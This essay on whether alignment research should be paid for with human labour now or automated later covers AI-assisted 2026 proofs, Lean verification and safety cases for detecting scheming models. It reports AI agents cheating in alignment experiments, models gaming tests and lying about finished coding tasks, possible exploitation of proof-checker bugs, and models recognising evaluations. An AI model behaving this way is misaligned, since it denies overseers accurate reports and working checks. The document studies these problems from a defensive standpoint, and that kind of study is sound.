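The fourth premise is that someone would already have bought the work if it mattered. Researchers had published the weak-to-strong problem in 2023, and several funders could have spent $120,000 on it, yet two Anthropic researchers given a week scored only 0.23 with the published methods. A sceptic can answer that the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows how little anyone had missed. That is a reasonable reading of the April experiment, though it rests on one trial of one method. The August trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to dismiss, because the agents came close to matching Anthropic's own alignment training on the problems the trial measured. Nobody had bought such work, but a shortage of researchers' time explains that at least as well as the work being worthless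 does, so the fourth premise is weak even for the tasks that are easiest to buy.

This supports the practical version of the argument more than the sceptical one, but the practical version is also weaker than it was. A funder who wanted more attempts at a problem, and had a good way to score them, should probably have paid people to make them in 2023. By late 2026 agents could make those attempts for much less. The same money would do more good if it paid people to build benchmarks, check the winning methods, look for cheating, and make the unscored judgements that Bowkis and colleagues say still need people, such as whether a result holds outside the experiment.

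## Mathematics in 2026: results that prize money had not bought

Anthropic's August agents beat the paid researchers mostly by trying many versions of known ideas. Mathematics is a harder test of premise 2 of the pay-people-now argument, that someone could pay people to do what the AI does. In 2026 AI helped solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades, including two with million-dollar prizes.

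### A million dollars for a fact about primes

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It then equals zero at infinitely many points whose real part lies between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that the real part of all these zeros is exactly ½. If this is true, the best simple estimate of the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*. For *x* = 10¹⁰⁰, the true count has 98 digits, and the estimate would get about the first half of them right.

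Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof. The offer dates from 2000 and covers seven Millennium Prize Problems, but it had little visible effect on this one. In *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, from May 2026, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University sums up the state of research as "nothing is happening" and says he doesn't expect that to change.

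The lack of attempts makes the prize a weaker test of premise 2 than it looks. A prize pays nothing for failure. If a mathematician thinks ten years of work would give a 1% chance of a proof, the prize is worth $10,000 on average, or $1,000 a year, which is no reason to drop other research. However, universities have paid number theorists salaries for generations, and a proof would have made its author famous. More money would probably have led to more attempts, but nobody could have said what the recruits should try.

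### Six weeks with Claude

AI's first serious attempt to prove the hypothesis failed. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had asked Claude for a proof and got a smaller result about the zeta function instead. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, and the number theorist James Maynard saw no way to get from its approaches to a proof of the full hypothesis.

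On October 6 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the zeros of the zeta function stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie, but they need not all lie on its middle line.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Alpöge's timeline as October 6 to November 16, just under six weeks. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035.

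By Alpöge's account, he provided the direction and Claude did much of the execution. He had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

He singled out one of Claude's suggestions. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a function that equals zero many times over at the same points, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed studying the primes up to *X* with a chain of about √*X* theta lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million.

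*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines how the argument uses these chains. They limit how far a certain sum over the primes can rise above its expected value at every point of some very long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the middle line would conflict with that limit, so there are none there. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

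The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that current AI could not have managed without it. That seems right about this proof, but it doesn't rescue premise 2, because exceptional mathematicians had been available since 1859 and had not found a proof without AI.

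### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The proof has 17 million lines. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Reading it at one line every six seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 14 years.

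Volunteers certified the proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people got the same result.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
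4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, and Joachim Breitner had only just written one of the two. His *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone told it to. Still, the precaution was sensible, because agents cheated in both of Anthropic's alignment experiments.

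These checks work whether or not anyone trusts Claude, so people can accept a theorem from a very capable AI without first making that AI trustworthy. This avoids the dilemma about weak and strong AI.

Few people feel they have learned much from the proof so far. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so this one hardly counts. The theorem is true even if they are right, since their complaint is about what mathematics is for.

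### A walk from corner to corner

The Hirsch conjecture carried no Millennium Prize. It comes from linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when resources are limited. A bakery, for example, might use it to decide how many loaves and cakes to make from a fixed amount of flour and oven time. The possible plans form a shape with flat sides, and if a best plan exists, at least one can be found at a corner. A standard technique, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner along the edges until it finds the best one.

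In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that any two corners of a shape with *n* flat sides and *d* dimensions are connected by a path of at most *n* − *d* edges. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and any two of its corners are at most three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a shape that exceeds this limit, but only by about 5%.

Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*² or *n*³*d*, would always be enough, a question known as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that experts disagreed about it and that most would not have bet either way. The mathematician Gil Kalai organised an open online collaboration in 2010 to settle the conjecture, but it did not succeed.

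OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on November 24, 2026. For any polynomial in *n*, there is a polytope with *n* facets and two vertices whose shortest connecting path along edges has more steps than the polynomial allows. This holds even if each step can jump between any two vertices of the same face, as long as the dimension of the face grows slowly enough with *n*. Kalai (2026) adds in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI also proved the sunflower conjecture, the subject of his other open collaboration, on the same day. Huiberts, who works on the theory of the simplex method, had not read the Hirsch proof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate.

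*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI credits the result to an unnamed internal model and has not disclosed how much computing it used or how far researchers steered the work. So nobody outside the company can compare the cost of the result with the price of a team of mathematicians.

### What had been scarce?

The other prize problem solved in 2026 seems the one most likely to have been held up by a shortage of skilled labor. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize question is whether a smooth flow can break down. In September OpenAI proved that it can if an outside force pushes the fluid. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, with heavy use of AI, proved that it can without one. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity,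 and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that their proof follows one of the routes that experts expected. It constructs an approximate solution by computer and then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. A large, well-paid team might have carried out that plan, whereas no comparable plan existed for the Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians differ over whether AI has supplied new ideas or only new combinations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October proof introduced no new concepts, although experts had expected a proof to require them. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Similarly, Tao's first impression was that Alpöge's proof drew on the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a set of conjectured links between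 number theory and other fields.

The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof". Arul Shankar, a number theorist, went further in OpenAI's announcement of a geometry result in May, saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas", according to Physics World.

Who is right matters little to the pay-people-now argument. Research that depends on a connection nobody has noticed is limited by insight, even if both of the ideas to be connected are already in textbooks.

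Finding such connections takes breadth. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used Claude to compare five proofs written in Lean, two of them found with AI. He divided mathematics into 35 fields and assigned each proof step to one. He reports that the Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields and that 29% of the links between its steps join different fields, both the highest figures of the five. He warns that he isn't a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic, so the numbers are only suggestive.

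Breadth of knowledge is hard to get by hiring people. Thirty-five fields make 595 pairs, and a mathematician who knows three of the fields well can notice connections in only three of those pairs. A funder could hire one expert from each field, but someone would still have to know which two should talk to each other, and about what.

Persistence seems to have mattered less. Claude's 650 failed ideas would have taken a person more than twelve years at a week each, and few mathematicians could spend that long, but those attempts did not lead to the hypothesis. The successful attempt had Alpöge's direction and perhaps a better model.

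Working hours mattered mainly for writing the proof out, which people could not have started until someone had the argument. If a person could write 100 lines of finished Lean a day, 17 million lines would take about 680 working years. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $200 million, or 200 times the prize. People would surely have written a shorter proof, and Alpöge expects massive simplifications.

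### Would this work for alignment?

These results should make people less confident about what AI can't do. One LessWrong participant wanted to pay Tao ten million dollars to work on alignment. According to Zador, Tao said on a podcast in October that AI still couldn't touch the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Someone who now says that AI will never supply the missing ideas in alignment could be just as wrong, and years of failure by well-funded humans would be poor evidence that they are right.

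The pay-people-now argument concerns weak AI doing tasks that people can also do. But the AI behind these proofs was stronger, and Claude contributed steps to the Riemann proof that no competent person had found. The argument still holds, but it applies to less and less of what AI can do in mathematics.

The bigger difference is in what people can check. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky finds this alarming because developers can test whether an AI has become more capable. They have no comparable test for much of alignment. For example, the ELK contest sought ways to get honest answers from an AI about things people can't verify, and nobody has turned "honest" into a statement Lean could check.

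Even an exact statement might be about the wrong thing, as the Hirsch result illustrates. The disproof rules out a fast simplex method of the traditional kind, which visits only exact corners. Huiberts calls that description of the method a gross oversimplification. Real software uses tricks such as slightly shifting the limits of the problem, and she and her colleagues had already proved that one such version is fast. She also passes on an AI's estimate that the smallest shape in the disproof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. Similarly, if a computer certified that an idealised AI always accepts correction, people would still have to judge whether a trained neural network is enough like the ideal.

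That also makes understanding more important in alignment than in number theory. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao calls for less emphasis on generating proofs and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing them. Mathematicians can accept the Riemann hypothesis now and digest the proof later, but a developer who releases a system because of a theorem needs to know beforehand what the theorem assumes.

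Nobody seems to have announced an AI solution to a major open problem in alignment theory. Researchers could try AI on some problems there, since the impossibility theorems about ELK show that people can state parts of the subject exactly, and the Alignment Research Center's contest on estimating the behaviour of random networks has a numerical score. But alignment has few such problems, whereas number theorists had a precise target from 1859. Funders could pay people to write more exact problems now, provided that those people know enough about real AI systems to make the resulting proofs relevant.

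## Safety cases: work that is hard to check whoever does it

An AI company has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to use. No computer can certify that decision the way Lean certified the Riemann proof, so some companies plan to justify it with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes this as a report that makes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method to 1965, when Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power.

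Safety cases work best for machines that engineers understand. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on stable designs and known ways of failing. An AI model's abilities emerge unpredictably from training, and its behaviour changes with the prompt. In 2024 AISI thought developers could still rely on the simple argument that their models weren't capable of the worst harms. But it said nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models, because every method for making them safe depended on unanswered research questions.

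### An imagined safety case

Suppose a company has trained a model to work as a research assistant. The company wants to show that the model isn't scheming, which means secretly working towards a goal of its own. According to Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, it needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that connects the two. With invented numbers, its safety case might go like this:

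| Step | Result | Can a fixed measure score it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say what "safe" means | The chance that the model is scheming is below 1 in 1,000 | No |
| Put the model in 2,000 situations where lying would help it | It lies in 3 | Yes |
| Train 50 small models to hide a goal, and try to catch them with a detection tool | The tool catches 47 | Yes |
| Use the tool on the new model | The tool finds no hidden goal | Yes |
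| Judge whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests | Probably not | No |
| Judge whether the tool would catch a goal that nobody had planted | Probably | No |
| Combine all this into one probability | 1 in 2,000 | No |
| Decide whether to use the model | Yes | No |

Hired people or AI agents could do all the scored steps, and Anthropic's agents did comparable work in August for a few dollars an hour. But the verdict depends mostly on the unscored steps. If the model recognised the tests, for example, its good behaviour in 2,000 situations means very little. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports similar gaps. Its benchmarks are only proxies for a model's behaviour in real use, and it didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Anyone who cited those results in a safety case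 would have to judge how much these gaps matter.

The final probability is also less exact than it looks. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to quantify confidence in these arguments, so "1 in 2,000" would be an expert's opinion. They suggest having a red team look for flaws in a safety case before it reaches the decision-maker.

A dispute from 2026 shows that such reviews can find serious problems. In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on some non-public material from Anthropic, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Both organisations employ professional AI evaluators,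 yet they disagreed about whether the argument was good enough.

Feakins and colleagues complain instead that AI safety cases concentrate too much on testing finished models. Engineers trust an aircraft because of the decisions they made throughout its design, not only because of its test flights. A safety case that ignores those earlier decisions can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the company already planned to do. In the imagined case, Feakins and colleagues would also want to know what the company did during training to make scheming less likely. That would add rows to the table, many of which would also need judgement.

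### How good research can support a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, like proving a theorem, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Reasonable experts may disagree about the answer to a fuzzy task. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For instance, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though they can't say exactly what makes it one. The paper is mainly about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Most of the unscored judgements in the imagined safety case are of this kind.

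Scientists have often been bad at such judgements. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Their mistake harmed nobody, but a company that wrongly decides a dangerous model is safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

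Bowkis and colleagues consider the usual bootstrapping plan, in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Before using a new generation, the developers need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents aren't scheming. A safety case is one form this could take. They assume that the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

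One reason is that individual results may be wrong even if no one intends harm, because an agent can learn its trainers' mistakes, as in Yudkowsky's example of the foundation.

The other reason is that people may combine correct results badly. In the paper's example, an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they are very reassuring. But they might all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory might be wrong.

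The paper gives no numbers for this example, but a simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that before anyone reads the papers, the successor is as likely to be scheming as not. If it isn't scheming, every paper will be reassuring. If it is, each paper still has a 50% chance of being reassuring. After ten reassuring papers, the chance that the successor is scheming is

*r* / (1 + *r*)

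where *r* is the probability that all the papers would be reassuring if it were scheming. For independent papers, *r* is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the chance of scheming is about 0.1%.

Now suppose the papers share a theory that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, they will all be reassuring whether or not the successor is scheming. Then *r* is 0.1 + 0.9/2¹⁰, or about 0.101, and the chance of scheming is about 9%. Someone who treated the papers as independent would underestimate that chance by a factor of about 90.

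| Evidence | Chance that the successor is scheming |
| --- | --- |
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% |
| Ten papers that share a theory | 9.2% |
| A hundred papers that share a theory | 9.1% |
| Five papers on each of two unrelated theories | 1.6% |
| Ten papers that share a theory, after other work cuts the chance that it is wrong to 1% | 1.1% |

In this model, another ninety papers of the same kind are almost worthless, whether people or AI write them. Testing the shared theory or starting from a different one would help far more. So a safety case isn't limited by labor in the ordinary sense, and extra work is valuable only if someone notices what the existing papers have in common.

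It can be difficult to tell how papers depend on one another. Two papers that use the same technique are obviously connected, but other connections are hidden, and some appear only when several papers are considered together. A developer could avoid the problem by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but it would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from safety engineering, where some experts propose drawing networks that show how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

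### Are an AI's mistakes worse than a person's?

Research done by humans can fail in all these ways too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why mistakes in research done by AI may be harder to find.

The first is optimisation. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can spot 90 of them. If training eliminates those 90, the reviewers will find nothing wrong with the agent's later work, although it still contains the other ten kinds. Human researchers also try to please their reviewers, but no training process alters their brains after each review.

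Mistakes by today's AI models are often easy to catch. The paper reports that when a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of cases. If training reduced these numbers, the models might have become more honest, or better at hiding the same behaviour.

AI also makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Reviewers used to human work may not think to check the file name. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent's writing could reveal a test through signs a reviewer wouldn't notice.

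People might also be unable to follow the arguments, because a solution for superintelligence might depend on concepts they don't have. Safety cases have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the steps people can't follow.

AI agents may all make the same mistakes, because they share training data and often weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). People don't think fully independently either, as the many similar entries to the ELK contest suggest.

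The paper's introduction adds that agents can produce far more research than people. This pressures reviewers to skim and creates more opportunities for hidden connections between results.

Most of these reasons apply even to an AI that is no better at research than a competent person. It can still have unusual blind spots, share them with its copies and learn to please its reviewers. Only the worry about incomprehensible arguments depends mainly on the AI being more capable than people.

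### Can training fix this?

People's approval is an unreliable guide on these tasks, so Bowkis and colleagues look for other ways to train agents for them. One is to train an agent on a similar task that people can grade, and hope that the skill generalises. For example, developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may only learn how those tests work. The developers also can't easily check whether the skill has transferred, since they can't grade the task they care about.

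The other approach is scalable oversight, in particular methods that split a hard question into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a normal one. That is acceptable if each is easier than the original, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers when they are probabilities that depend on one another.

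Some of the experiments the paper proposes would give paid people useful work now. Researchers could give non-experts a problem that experts can grade, and see which kinds of AI help improve the non-experts' judgement. Or one team could get an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them. As in the earlier debate experiments, people would act as judges, and AI can't easily replace them because the experiments measure human judgement.

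### Carlsmith's case for automating in stages

Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He points out that the same is true in nuclear power and aerospace. He is cautiously optimistic that people can reach an alignment MVP (AI that safely matches top human experts at alignment research) without major new ideas that experiments can't test. He thinks this mainly requires a huge amount of the experimental work that researchers already do.

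He would therefore automate research that people can check with experiments or proofs, and use it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then try different methods of oversight to get the right results from the AI. If a method works for them, it might also work for people judging alignment research they don't fully understand.

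Philosophy is harder to test in this way because philosophers agree on fewer answers. But researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps readers find the ones they missed on their own. Automated researchers could run many such experiments and design new ones.

Carlsmith would study the AI as well as its work. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed, consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be worth much less. If developers had good evidence that an AI was really trying to help, they could rely on its work with weaker checks. They might get that evidence by examining its internals or by seeing how its behaviour changes as tasks get harder.

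*Automation collapse*, an essay that advertises jobs on AISI's safety cases team, describes a difficulty for plans like this. Suppose an AI invents a training method and people accept it because the resulting models pass certain experiments. They still need an argument that the experiments would have caught an unsafe model. If they write it themselves, they have to do much the same safety work as if people had invented the method. If the AI writes it, they have to check the AI's reasoning. Automation might still make research much faster, but people would still need a convincing argument.

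A reader of Carlsmith's essay made the related objection that ordinary science needs conceptual work too. Carlsmith replied that he expects companies to work hard on automating sciences such as biology and physics, and that whatever makes this possible should help with alignment.

Carlsmith and the AISI researchers recommend some of the same experiments. They mainly disagree about how strongly success on questions people can grade predicts success on questions people can't grade. Carlsmith notes that people often make confident predictions about situations they have never observed. For example, the first time you hand a friend a knife, you can already be sure he won't stab you. Bowkis and colleagues would probably answer that we understand our friends much better than we understand AI, and that a wrong prediction about AI could be catastrophic. Carlsmith accepts that the stakes are unusually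 high.

Carlsmith and the AISI researchers may also disagree about whether a safety case can rest on several independent kinds of evidence. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reports that Carlsmith thinks it could, and that this would make the case reasonably easy to check. In the simple model above, two unrelated theories reduced the risk from about 9% to 1.6%. The AISI researchers worry that theories that look unrelated will share an assumption. Argument can't settle this, but the experiment with hidden errors might show how often reviewers miss shared assumptions.

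### Who would act on a safety case?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is structural, and that both the hopes and the worries about AI ability miss this. On its account, automated alignment research won't achieve much unless people build the institutional capacity for it. The paper criticises the "big" claim that alignment research is held back by a lack of AI capability and will therefore speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some forecasters have inferred from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

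For safety cases, this capacity would include outside reviewers with access to a company's evidence, and someone with the authority to stop a release. Agreed standards would also help. Feakins and colleagues note that carmakers have an international safety standard and that British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, but frontier AI has no equivalent. A more capable model could write a better safety case, and perhaps a better draft standard, but it couldn't make a company share its evidence or delay a profitable release because a reviewer objected. These arrangements also take time to set up, so a company that waits until the critical period to start may have excellent research but nobody in a position to act on it.

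The title probably overstates the point. METR had the access it needed to review Anthropic's report, and the two organisations still disagreed, so good institutions don't make the judgement easy, but they did make the disagreement visible. People can also do this work now, although money may not be enough if companies don't keep their promises, as Leike says happened with the Superalignment team.

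### People or AI, at equal skill?

If a person and an AI are equally good at judging safety cases, a company has reason to prefer the person. Carlsmith observes that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good research, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. In a footnote, he adds that if we had plenty of time, it would make sense to rely as much as possible on the labor we trust most, which would probably be human for a while. People's mistakes are also more familiar, and a group of people is less likely to share the same mistakes than a group of copies of one AI.

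The last advantage can outweigh a large difference in price. Suppose a competent reviewer misses a certain flaw 30% of the time. Two such people whose mistakes are unrelated will both miss it only 9% of the time. If an AI also misses it 30% of the time and its copies always make the same mistakes, ten copies will still miss it 30% of the time. In practice, people's mistakes are partly related and copies' mistakes are not always identical, so the difference is smaller. But at $150 an hour, a full week from both people would cost $12,000, which a company that could afford to train the model could easily pay. The company should probably use AI as well, since a person and an AI with different blind spots may catch more than two similar people.

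So the practical version of the pay-people-now argument is stronger here than it was for tasks with a score, where agents had become much cheaper. Its weakness is that a company can buy reviewers' time without being able to tell whether their verdict is right. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano on alignment. Both are human, and Yudkowsky considers both honest, but people still couldn't settle who was right. If two companies each hired one of them to write a safety case, they would get different answers, and like Wentworth's client, neither could be sure it had chosen the right expert.

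Hiring more people of the same kind wouldn't solve this, so it matters whom a funder pays. Africa argued in March 2026 that funders should stop paying people to carry out well-specified experiments and instead pay researchers who are good at turning vague worries into precise questions. One of his examples is working out what a safety case about scheming would have to show. He expected AI to remain a poor substitute for that judgement for at least 18 months, though similar forecasts about mathematics turned out to be wrong. Two researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly thought that AI would produce ideas easily, and that the hard part would be telling the good ones from the bad.

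Some of this work also can't wait for better AI. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. If nobody records why a company chose one training method over another, or which warning signs it decided to ignore, an AI that writes the safety case two years later will have to guess.
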